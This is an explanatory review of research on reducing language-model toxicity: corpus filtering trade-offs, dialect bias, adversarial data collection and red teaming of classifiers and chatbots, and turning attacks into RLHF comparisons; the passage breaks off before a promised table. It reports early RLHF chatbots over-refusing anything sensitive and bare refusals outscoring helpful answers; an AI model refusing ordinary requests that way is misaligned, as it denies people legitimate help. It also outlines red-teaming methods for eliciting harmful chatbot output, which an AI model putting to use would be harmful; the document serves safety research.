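| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
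| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Any word on C4's blocklist | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – |
| Score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

Heavier filtering made the models less toxic, but also worse at recognising toxicity and answering questions. Even with the harshest filter, 55% of toxic prompts drew a toxic continuation within 25 tries, compared with 85% without filtering. The blocklist and the Perspective threshold of 0.5 reduced toxicity identification equally, but the threshold reduced toxic generation by more. Filtering the Pile had smaller effects in the same direction. Keeping 60% of it reduced toxic generation by 31% and identification by 2.7%.

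Small differences in these figures are unreliable because each corpus usually got only one training run. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames and 1.6 on one round of DynaHate. These differences nearly cancel when averaged over the four test sets, so the overall trend is more reliable than any one step in it. The drop under the harshest filter is too large to be noise of that size. It was largest on the later round of DynaHate, which tests recognition of hateful text that people wrote to slip past a classifier. The score there fell from 84.2 to 75.6, compared with a fall from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen.

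The last row of the table shows the effect of an inverse toxicity filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of C4. The resulting model was better at toxicity identification and question answering but produced more toxic output. Longpre and colleagues recommend this filter for models meant to work with toxic text, such as those used for content moderation. More generally, they advise developers to protect toxicity identification during pretraining and reduce toxic output afterwards. The size of the effect is puzzling because removing 8% of a corpus raises the concentration of everything else by less than a tenth. Perhaps the least toxic pages are also uninformative, in which case removing them would help a model for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

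### The effect of having less text

A smaller corpus could make a model worse regardless of what the filter removed, and Longpre and colleagues raise this possibility for their question-answering results. Every model trained for the same 88,064 steps, but those with smaller corpora saw less distinct text and repeated it more often. They did not run the obvious control of removing the same amount of text at random.

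Longpre and colleagues also trained models on the Pile with one kind of source removed. Removing code and mathematics, which make up 19% of the Pile, raised toxicity identification by 0.2%, and removing biomedical papers, 15% of it, lowered identification by 0.2%. A toxicity filter that removed 9% of the Pile lowered it by 1.0%, and removing books, 7% of the Pile, lowered it by 1.3%. Books contain far more profane and sexual text than the rest of the Pile. The drop in identification therefore seems to come from losing text that contains abuse, not simply from having less text.

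Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, held the amount of clean text constant and added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, up to a quarter of the corpus. They trained two models of about a billion parameters for each mixture. As the share of 4chan rose, the models got steadily better at detecting toxic text, and their own output got more toxic. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, improved with moderate amounts of 4chan. The models with more 4chan also trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens against 20.1 billion, which may have affected the results. A shortage of clean text cannot explain them, because every model trained on the same amount of it.

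The loss in question answering is harder to attribute to the removal of toxic content itself. Documents in C4 that Perspective scores as highly toxic are two and a half times as long as the average, and a separate classifier rates their quality above that of the least toxic documents. A toxicity filter therefore removes long, well-formed text, which a model may need for reasons unrelated to toxicity. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran the missing control, removing harmless text instead, on a very small scale with BERT-like models and a corpus of 100 million words. Removing the toxic sentences, about 3% of the total, slightly hurt the models' grasp of language, and removing as many harmless sentences hurt it about as much. In those models, at least, performance fell because there was less text.

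Quality filtering can improve a model's performance on some tasks even though it shrinks the training corpus. Longpre and colleagues applied the classifier Google used for PaLM, which favours pages resembling Wikipedia and books. Removing the lowest-rated 9% of C4 raised question-answering scores by 2.5%, and even removing 54% raised them by 0.7%. Toxicity identification improved by up to 1.8%, but toxic generation also rose by 7% to 11%.

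This is partly because books score well on this classifier despite their strong language and erotic scenes, and the pages it rates highly are about as profane and toxic as those it rates poorly. There must be another cause too, because removing the *highest*-rated pages also raised toxic generation, by about 10%. The increase may be smaller, since it is between 3% and 6% when measured against the other set of scores for unfiltered C4.

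Quality filters may lose their advantage as training compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl. The smallest models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample, given enough passes over the data. They tested no toxicity filter, but their result suggests that gains and losses measured in 2023 at 1.5 billion parameters may not hold for models trained with far more compute.

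### Filtering the corpus or steering the output

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared corpus filtering with two methods that act while the model generates text. At DeepMind, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 with its blocklist applied. They trained further copies on only the documents that Perspective scored below 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus, respectively.

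The output filter drew up to four continuations and returned the first one that a separate toxicity classifier accepted, or the least toxic one if it accepted none. The other method, plug-and-play steering (PPLM), uses a small classifier on the model's internal activations to nudge them towards harmless text at each step. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Method | Toxic openings | Harmless openings |
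|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Corpus filtered at 0.2 | 63% | 28% |
| Corpus filtered at 0.1 | 56% | 20% |
| Corpus filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% |
| PPLM steering | 76% | 25% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Corpus filtered at 0.05, plus output filter | 8% | 1% |

The output filter worked better than even the strictest corpus filter and needed no new pretraining, though it can quadruple the compute needed for each response. Using both filters worked better than using either alone.

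The thresholds in this study aren't equivalent to those in Longpre's, so a developer can't take a threshold from one paper and expect the effects described in the other. Welbl and colleagues report that only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more, yet Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of their data at that threshold. The blocklist had already removed some toxic pages from Welbl's copy, but Dodge and colleagues found that it removes only 8% of documents, so it can't explain the whole gap. The two teams may also have scored long pages differently.

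Corpus filtering also made Welbl's models worse at predicting text. The harshest filter raised loss, the average negative log-probability of each token, by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.90 on those most likely to be. This means the filtered model typically gave each token 84% of the probability that the standard model gave it in the first group, and 41% in the second. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The mildest filter raised loss less, by 0.03 and 0.54 on the same two groups.

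A toxicity classifier built on the model's activations also got worse under the harshest filter. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.78 to 0.73. A different team, using a different method, thus found the same trade-off between toxic generation and toxicity identification.

### Where people disagree with the scores

Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. Average human ratings tracked Perspective's scores across the methods, so detoxification also works by human standards.

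The agreement did not hold for the outputs with the highest scores. After strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective marked as likely toxic to be harmless. As real abuse becomes rarer, mistakes make up a larger share of what the classifier flags, as also happens when a filter is applied to web text. Among the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Beyond some point, a lower score may only mean that the model mentions gay people less.

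### Text about and by minority groups

Welbl and colleagues compared how well the standard and filtered models predicted text about different groups. The standard model did almost equally well on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised both losses, but the increase was larger for women. Among ethnic groups, the largest increase was for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the standard model had predicted better than sentences about European Americans. Filtering also worsened predictions of tweets in African American English more than predictions of tweets in White-aligned English. The standard model was already much worse at predicting African American English (5.53 against 4.77), probably because C4 contains so little of it.

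The effect on generated text is less clear. When tweets were used as prompts, the share that drew a toxic continuation fell from 72% to 22% for African American English and from 59% to 14% for White-aligned English, leaving a gap between the dialects. Human raters judged 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect and found similar toxicity in both dialects, so Perspective may have been reacting to the dialect itself.

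Loss can also hide bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts at least a share $\varepsilon$ of candidate texts, it can raise the loss per token on a document of $n$ tokens by no more than

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

The limit is 0.046 for a 100-token document and a filter that accepts one text in a hundred. A filter that rejected nearly every mention of actresses could therefore have little effect on this measure. Although a large gap in loss between groups is good evidence of bias, fairness can't be reliably inferred from a small one.

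When Longpre and colleagues warn about data filters, they also cite *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021). Xu and colleagues found serious harm to minority dialects, but they detoxified a finished model, GPT-2 medium, rather than filtering a pretraining corpus. They used four methods: further training on harmless comments, PPLM, an output filter, and GeDi, which adjusts the model's word choices using a second, smaller model.

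PPLM roughly doubled the model's perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Before any detoxification, perplexity was already about three times higher on tweets in African American English than on equivalent ones in White-aligned English. GeDi at its strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models wrote worse continuations for African American English, and in particular tended to change the subject.

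Further training on harmless comments is the method closest to corpus filtering because it also changes the training data, but it starts from a model that has already learned from toxic text. The direct evidence that pretraining filters harm minority dialects comes from Welbl et al. The 400-fold figure applies only to GeDi.

### How one filter can lower toxicity and create bias

Xu and colleagues trace the harm to the labeled data that toxicity classifiers learn from. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Because much abuse targets minorities, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" also appear more often in toxic comments than in ordinary ones, even when every label is right. A classifier trained on this data learns to treat the dialect and the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

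Suppose 10,000 documents mention some minority, and 500 of them are abusive. A filter that catches 80% of the abusive documents and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless ones removes 400 abusive documents and 1,425 harmless ones, reducing the abusive share from 5% to 1.2%. If the same filter wrongly flags only 2% of harmless documents on other subjects, it removes harmless documents that mention the minority at over seven times the rate of other harmless documents. The same filtering therefore makes the corpus less toxic and introduces a bias in what it covers.

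The problem is worse when the classifier that filtered the corpus is also used to test the model. The 1,425 harmless documents would have taught the model to write sentences that the classifier mistakes for abuse. Removing them therefore improves the model's toxicity score, just as removing abusive documents does.

How much harm filtering does probably depends on the threshold. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that Perspective, at their threshold of 0.8, removed nearly equal shares (0.11% to 0.13%) of web sentences naming Western men, Western women, and men and women of post-colonial origin. Those sentences name people with Wikipedia pages, so they are weak evidence of how the filter treats dialect or words such as "gay". Welbl's thresholds were also far stricter. Perspective's scores are meant as probabilities, so a filter at 0.05 removes pages that are up to 95% likely to be harmless. Among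 such pages, a weak association between the score and a dialect or group can easily determine which ones stay.

Filtering can also reduce a model's bias toward stereotyped sentences. When Trhlik and colleagues removed toxic sentences from their small corpus, this bias fell more than when they removed harmless sentences instead. They measured which of two sentences a model prefers, whereas Welbl and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text about each group. A filter could therefore reduce the preference for stereotypes while making the model worse at predicting text about some groups.

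### Larger models, and the missing stage

The 2025 experiments with Olmo and 4chan support the trade-off, but they used models about the size of Longpre's and far less text. Larger filtering experiments have measured other things. Minder and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, filtering harmful documents by leaving them in the training batches but ignoring the model's errors on them. The filtered and unfiltered models therefore saw everything else in the same order and equally often, which avoids the extra repetition in Longpre's design. After supervised fine-tuning, they tested the model's values and resistance to attack, but not whether it could recognise toxic text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filtered and unfiltered runs matched at 550 billion tokens, but the filter targeted hazardous knowledge instead of abuse.

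Results on medical text suggest that the trade-off could grow with scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering out medical text became more effective as models grew. For the largest, it reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in compute would have. If filtering toxic text has a similar effect, a large model trained on the filtered corpus would be much worse at both writing abuse and recognising it. The effect may be smaller for toxicity, because insults are easier to learn than pharmacology and any real filter will miss some of them.

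Longpre, Welbl and Xu did not use preference tuning, so their toxicity figures give only the base rate of insults before a reward model has had any effect. The identification results are these studies' closest evidence on whether filtering would weaken the reward model itself. A fall from 84% to 76% on adversarial examples would seriously handicap a reward model if it carried over. But a reward model is trained on comparisons between responses rather than labelled comments, and it might learn from those comparisons what the filter removed.

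## How people are asked to make a model fail

A filter takes abusive text away from a model. Adversarial data collection adds some back, with labels, and concentrates on text that the current system handles badly. The method is a loop:

1. Train a model and let people send it messages.
2. Pay them to find inputs it handles badly.
3. Label what they find, ideally with other people checking the labels.
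4. Retrain the model with the new examples included, and return to step 2 with the retrained model.

Once the model has been retrained to handle an attack, people have to look for another.

Broad instructions let people invent their own attacks, while narrow ones produce more examples of a harm the developer already had in mind. Paying per example encourages people to work fast. A bonus for each success encourages harder examples but also tempts people to submit doubtful ones, so someone has to check them. Showing people the model's classification or reply immediately lets them learn its weaknesses within a few tries. People find the faults of the particular model they are given, and if it never changes, they can keep using the same trick.

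### Messages written to fool a classifier

The InstructGPT paper cited *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) for this idea. That study examined a classifier that marks messages as safe or offensive, not a chatbot. The researchers built the first version on BERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

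Crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked safe. A message counted as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Half the time the interface suggested a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to make the messages more varied. Workers saw the result immediately and had two tries to earn each of five points. The points had no cash value and were used only to make the task more like a game. From the second round on, a message succeeded only if both the original classifier and the latest retrained one marked it safe.

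Dinan and colleagues collected 1,000 successful messages in each of three rounds. As a control, they asked workers to write 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat. They then added nine safe messages for every offensive one and trained classifiers on each collection together with the Wikipedia comments.

In samples of 100 messages each from the control collection and the first adversarial round, profanity appeared in 13% of the control messages and none of the adversarial ones. The adversarial messages more often used negation (23% against 12%), used figurative language (19% against 11%) and targeted protected groups (25% against 16%), but they contained less bullying (28% against 60%). Trying to beat a classifier thus pushed people towards hostile messages without swear words, which word lists miss.

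The table gives F1 scores for detecting offensive messages, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test messages | Original classifier | Control, 3,000 messages | Adversarial, round 1 | Adversarial, rounds 1–2 | Adversarial, rounds 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Control messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
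| Adversarial round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| All adversarial rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

The zeros follow from how the researchers selected the messages. A message entered round 2 only if the original classifier and the round 1 classifier had both marked it safe. Neither classifier detected any of those messages, so their recall and F1 are zero. The zeros also lower the pooled scores, which makes the rise from 40.6 to 67.6 across the adversarial classifiers look steeper than it should.

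The comparison with the control classifier, which scored 41.8 against the final adversarial classifier's 67.6, is fairer because nobody chose test messages that the control had missed. But the adversarial classifier had trained on messages from the same three rounds that supplied the test. The control had a similar advantage on ordinary offensive messages, the kind it had trained on, and there it scored 88.0 against the adversarial classifier's 83.7.

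A stricter test is to score a classifier on a later round that it wasn't trained on. The round 1 classifier, trained on only 1,000 adversarial messages, scored 32.1 on round 3, while a control classifier trained on 1,000 ordinary messages scored 12.3. The workers' average score also fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 and then 1.6, so the retrained classifiers were harder to fool. The extra requirement to fool the original classifier explains little of that fall, since fewer than 1% of messages fooled only the new classifier.

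Fooling the classifier became easier again when workers continued a conversation instead of writing a message from scratch. Their average rose to 2.89, because a reply can be harmless by itself but cruel in context, such as "do it" in response to someone who has just asked about hurting themselves. Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 such replies, and a classifier given the preceding conversation scored 66.4 on them, compared with 59.0 for one given only the reply.

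All of these results concern a detector. The study didn't train a text generator or measure one's output, and it leaves to future work whether the loop would make a generator safer. A better detector could screen a chatbot's replies or label its training data, but an F1 score of 67.6 doesn't measure how often a chatbot would insult people. Workers later attacked chatbots directly to create the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes as a continuation of Dinan's idea.

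### What happens after twenty rounds

Three rounds are too few to tell whether repeating the loop keeps improving the model. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds, but on textual inference, a task unrelated to toxicity in which a model reads a paragraph and decides whether a given sentence follows from it. They used only ten paragraphs so that the model would improve quickly.

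One group of workers wrote sentences without a model to fool, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Workers in the second and third groups earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model, provided other workers agreed on the correct answer. About 7,000 of each group's 11,000 sentences passed this check.

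The researchers and other specialists wrote about 1,000 test sentences without trying to fool any model. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but adding more helped little after that. By round 20, the model trained on data from the third group, which faced the retrained model, made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. Data collected against the unchanging model gave a result in between. The third group's sentences became more complex over the rounds, while the other groups' sentences stayed about as complex.

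The adversarial examples also helped a model that nobody had attacked. When Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model on each of the three collections, it scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the fixed target and 85.8% with data from the changing one. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but a few of them were more useful than many ordinary ones.

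The benefit did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two tests with other material, all three trained models performed about as well as each other and the model they started from. If the same holds for toxicity, 20 rounds of attacks on a few topics would make a model safer only on those topics. A project that can run only a few rounds may also do better with ordinary examples, at least if its model needs to handle ordinary inputs.

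### Attacks on chatbots

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold conversations with a chatbot and "make the AI behave badly". Red teaming means deliberately trying to elicit harmful output, to test a model or gather training data, and this project did both. The instructions listed a few possible topics and asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation.

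At each turn, the interface showed workers two replies, and they picked the more harmful one. Showing two replies doubled the chances of finding a fault, and each choice produced the kind of comparison that reward models are trained on. At the end of the conversation, workers rated their success from 0 to 4.

Workers did not know which model they were talking to. There were four types, each in versions with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

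- a plain language model, prompted with one example conversation
- the same model prompted with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a rejection-sampling model, which drew 16 replies and showed the two that a reward model rated least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF against that kind of reward model

Of the 38,961 attacks, 17,739 were on the largest model prompted with 14 examples, because the researchers trained the reward models on comparisons from those attacks. Every other combination of size and type received between about 1,150 and 3,100. The rejection-sampling and RLHF models therefore already incorporated one round of attack data before anyone attacked them.

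Ganguli and colleagues report that larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other types of model showed no trend with size. They based this on scores a reward model gave to the conversations, and the RLHF models had been trained to raise such scores. When workers rated their own success, no type of model showed a clear trend with size. The larger RLHF models may therefore have been safer, or only better at getting high scores from a reward model.

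By the workers' ratings, the chatbot was hardest to attack when it used rejection sampling, apparently because it gave evasive answers. Prompting it with 14 examples made no discernible difference, although the same team had earlier found that this method reduced toxicity on fixed test prompts. The team suspects that the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts are a much easier test than a person who keeps trying. A low toxicity score on such a test may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model resists attack.

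The attacks covered some harms much better than others. Reviewers labelled 1,000 conversations by topic and most often found discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common. Attacks involving lying and similar behaviour succeeded more often than attacks on the other common topics, perhaps because such behaviour is subtler.

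About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused one request and swapped in different words, since most earned a fixed amount ($7.50 to $9.50) per set of five conversations and could earn more by working faster. The workers chose the topics, and their tens of thousands of attempts left large gaps. Nobody asked for harmful code, although the models had trained partly on code, and the data lacked role-play attacks that the researchers found in their own informal tests.

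Different instructions might have closed some of those gaps. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human attackers. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and some never explained what counted as harmful. The researchers then rewrote instructions from five human exercises, including Ganguli's, to name different harms, and gave them to a language model playing the attacker.

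Changing the named harm typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they did not. The figures for examples and definitions are less reliable, because these features varied only between the five original sets of instructions, which differ in many other ways. A definition of harm may also make a language model refuse to attack when a paid worker would continue.

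### Deciding which attacks worked

An attack becomes training data only after somebody decides that it succeeded, and people often disagree about this. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' judgement. They later had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. Some workers had asked the model for technical instructions, which they and the reviewers may not have been qualified to judge.

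Individual automatic evaluators are more consistent, but they disagree with one another. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (*What Counts as Attack Success?*, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They then ran eight evaluators from these papers on the same set of responses from two models to an automated attack. The evaluators' attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses and found rates of 4.2% and 5.0%.

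OpenAI's moderation tool rated one model significantly more vulnerable than the other, although the human labels showed little difference. Most of the tool's extra flags were on refusals, usually of requests about bombs or other weapons. Training on the tool's labels would teach the model that refusing is harmful. One person's labels don't settle what counts as harm, but a refusal is easy to recognize as harmless.

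### Who attacks and who rates

Attackers may be professionals or crowdworkers, inside or outside the company that built the model, according to the definition in *STAR* (2024). More than half of the red teamers and related staff interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) had done the work for less than a year, but this proportion may not hold elsewhere because the researchers recruited interviewees through social networks and referrals.

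As a group, Ganguli's workers differed from the people chatbots most often insult. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 were White, 10 were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether attacks or success rates differed by workers' backgrounds.

There is better evidence that raters' backgrounds affect labels. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of a targeted group with those by other people. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than group members did, and content about Asian people as less toxic. A model trained only on outsiders' labels would therefore learn to avoid some harmless speech about the first three groups and to tolerate some insults against Asian people. The higher ratings for content about Black people fit Xu and colleagues' finding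 about crowdworkers who mistake African American English for abuse.

Researchers do not always record the rater characteristics that matter most. In a toxicity dataset discussed in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), religious leaning, age and sexuality had the most significant effects on ratings. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that non-White annotators scored the harm of AI-generated images differently from other annotators, even after images depicting race or nationality were removed. The effect was small, but it suggests that people's backgrounds affect their ratings even when the material isn't about their own group.

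Some judgements do not vary this way. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, which of two actions was preferable in a given situation, and found consistent answers across nationality, age and gender. Because the task did not involve abuse and the comparison left out race, religion and sexuality, this is weak evidence that different groups also agree about toxicity. But it suggests that developers need diverse raters more for some questions than for others.

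Recruiting a few people from each group doesn't solve the problem if the developer takes a majority vote, because the smaller group is outvoted whenever it disagrees. Some datasets keep the individual answers instead. *SimBench* (2025) describes one in which 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 adversarial conversations with a chatbot, giving an average of about 72 answers to each question. Few developers could afford that many ratings for every attack in a training set.

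### What the work does to people

Like content moderators, red teamers read disturbing text, but they also have to imagine and write what an abusive person would. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that imagining and writing abuse carries its own risks. They cite reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red teamers. They argue largely by comparison with other work, such as acting and conflict photography, and from an experiment in which people became distressed while giving electric shocks to a virtual character they knew was not real. These comparisons make harm plausible but do not show how common it is. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the question.

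Ganguli and colleagues reported that their workers enjoyed the task. In their published survey, the average rating was 0.31 out of 4 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive. But the survey covers 49 responses from 15 people who reviewed conversations. It was also optional, so anyone who found the work distressing could have stopped or not answered. These reviewers had unusually good conditions. They earned at least $20 an hour regardless of output, could preview and skip conversations, and had daily contact with the researchers. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how a contractor who has to meet a quota would feel.

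*AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, recommends tailoring support to the individual and warns that offering it is not enough unless managers at every level encourage people to use it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, also recognises a need for mental health support.

To protect workers, Ganguli and colleagues told them to choose only topics they could tolerate. This was a sensible precaution, but it is probably one reason the collection has relatively few attacks about child abuse and self-harm. A developer who wants those attacks has to assign the topics to people who have agreed to them and have support, or generate the attacks automatically.

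## How collected attacks are used in preference tuning

A collected attack consists of a message and the model's harmful reply. A developer can use it to train a detector, write a better reply for the model to copy, or make a comparison for a reward model. RLHF depends on these comparisons, and how people make them affects whether the tuned model can discuss a sensitive subject or only refuses.

### From an attack to a reward

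Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the pipeline that Anthropic used. If a crowdworker asks the chatbot for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the attack goes through these steps:

1. The model samples two replies. Say that one names an app for the job and the other refuses.
2. The worker picks the more harmful reply and marks how strong the preference is. The developer reverses the choice, so that the refusal counts as the preferred response, and drops the pair if the worker had only the weakest preference.
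3. The reward model scores both replies, and training widens the gap in the refusal's favour.
4. The message joins the prompts for reinforcement learning. The language model writes a new reply, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes replies like it more or less likely.

In the last step, the replies that the worker saw affect the language model only through what the reward model learned from them. DPO instead trains the language model directly on the pair of replies.

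The reward model learns more from a pair the more wrongly it scores it. If $g$ is the refusal's score minus the other reply's score, the loss falls at the rate $1-\sigma(g)$ as $g$ grows. The rate is 0.88 when the harmful reply scores two points higher, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and 0.05 when the refusal scores 2.94 points higher. Attacks that succeed against a rejection-sampling model, like the one Ganguli and colleagues tested, should therefore be especially useful. That system used a reward model to choose which two of 16 candidate replies to show, so if it showed a harmful reply and left out a harmless one, the reward model had ranked them wrongly.

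Some of what a reward model learns from collected attacks carries over to other attacks. Bai and colleagues' reward model gave significantly lower scores to harmful replies in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which other researchers had collected with other chatbots.

A detector can learn from far fewer attacks. Bai and colleagues first tried to recognise red-team prompts without using any harmful examples, by measuring how far a prompt's internal activations lay from those of ordinary requests for help. The best version reached an area under the ROC curve of about 0.85, and adding ten harmful examples raised this to 0.94. The ordinary and red-team prompts came from workers with different instructions, so part of the score may reflect a difference in style. A detector also only blocks messages or replies, and doesn't make the underlying model less likely to write insults or train it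 to write better replies.

A written safe answer shows the model what to do. People can write such answers, but Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model write them. A chatbot trained only to be helpful replied to red-team prompts, then repeatedly criticised its reply according to a written principle and rewrote it. In the wifi example, the first reply recommended an app, and the revision called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions.

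Copying good answers doesn't teach a model how much worse the alternatives are, and the team added a second stage that used comparisons. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and another model picked the better reply in each pair according to one of 16 principles. The researchers combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the model significantly more harmless after reinforcement learning than after supervised training alone. Because the second stage built on the first, this result shows that adding comparisons to written answers helped, but not which would do better with equal effort.

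### The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai and colleagues collected two datasets. For helpfulness, workers asked the chatbot for advice or gave it a task, and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Both kinds of conversation continued from the chosen reply, so the helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while the harmlessness ones tended to get worse. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and later found that their own judgments matched the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

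| Model that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling, usually from 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

To measure the conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons, varying the share of red-team data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance (50%) on the other, so they had learned something close to the opposite of the right rule for it. A model trained only on helpfulness data would tend to rate the reply that names the wifi app higher, and one trained only on red-team data would tend to rate a refusal higher even when the request was for a recipe.

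Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and red-team comparisons performed well on both, and larger models handled the mixture better. Giving the red-team comparisons ten times their normal weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. A large reward model can apparently distinguish the two kinds of request and score replies accordingly.

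Early in the project, many of the chatbots trained against these reward models gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues found that one such model's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the reward model's training data, while its helpfulness scores still had room to rise. They suspect that harmlessness is easier to learn, because a model only has to recognise a red-team prompt and decline it to score well, while a helpful answer takes knowledge and skill. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

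The weekly rounds also improved the chatbot. To check that the gain didn't come from having more data, the researchers trained one model on 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and another on an equal number drawn evenly from all three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the second model. But both models were trained only on helpfulness data, and the weekly rounds had collected no attacks. The experiment is therefore good evidence for collecting new comparisons as a model changes, but only indirect evidence for repeating red teaming.

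### Why a bare refusal wins

Suppose a user is angry about a neighbour's loud music and asks a chatbot for a cruel note about her nationality to post on her door. The chatbot could write the note, or it could reply "I can't help with that." It could also decline to insult her nationality, explain why, and draft a firm note about the noise. Most people would prefer the last reply.

Suppose that the chatbot writes the insult 60% of the time before tuning, the bare refusal 30% and the alternative note 10%. Raters prefer the bare refusal to the insult 95% of the time, as in the earlier example of an insult and a polite reply, which gives a reward gap of 2.94. The table shows the results of the formula for the best solution of the RLHF objective, with $\beta = 1$, under different assumptions about what else the raters compared.

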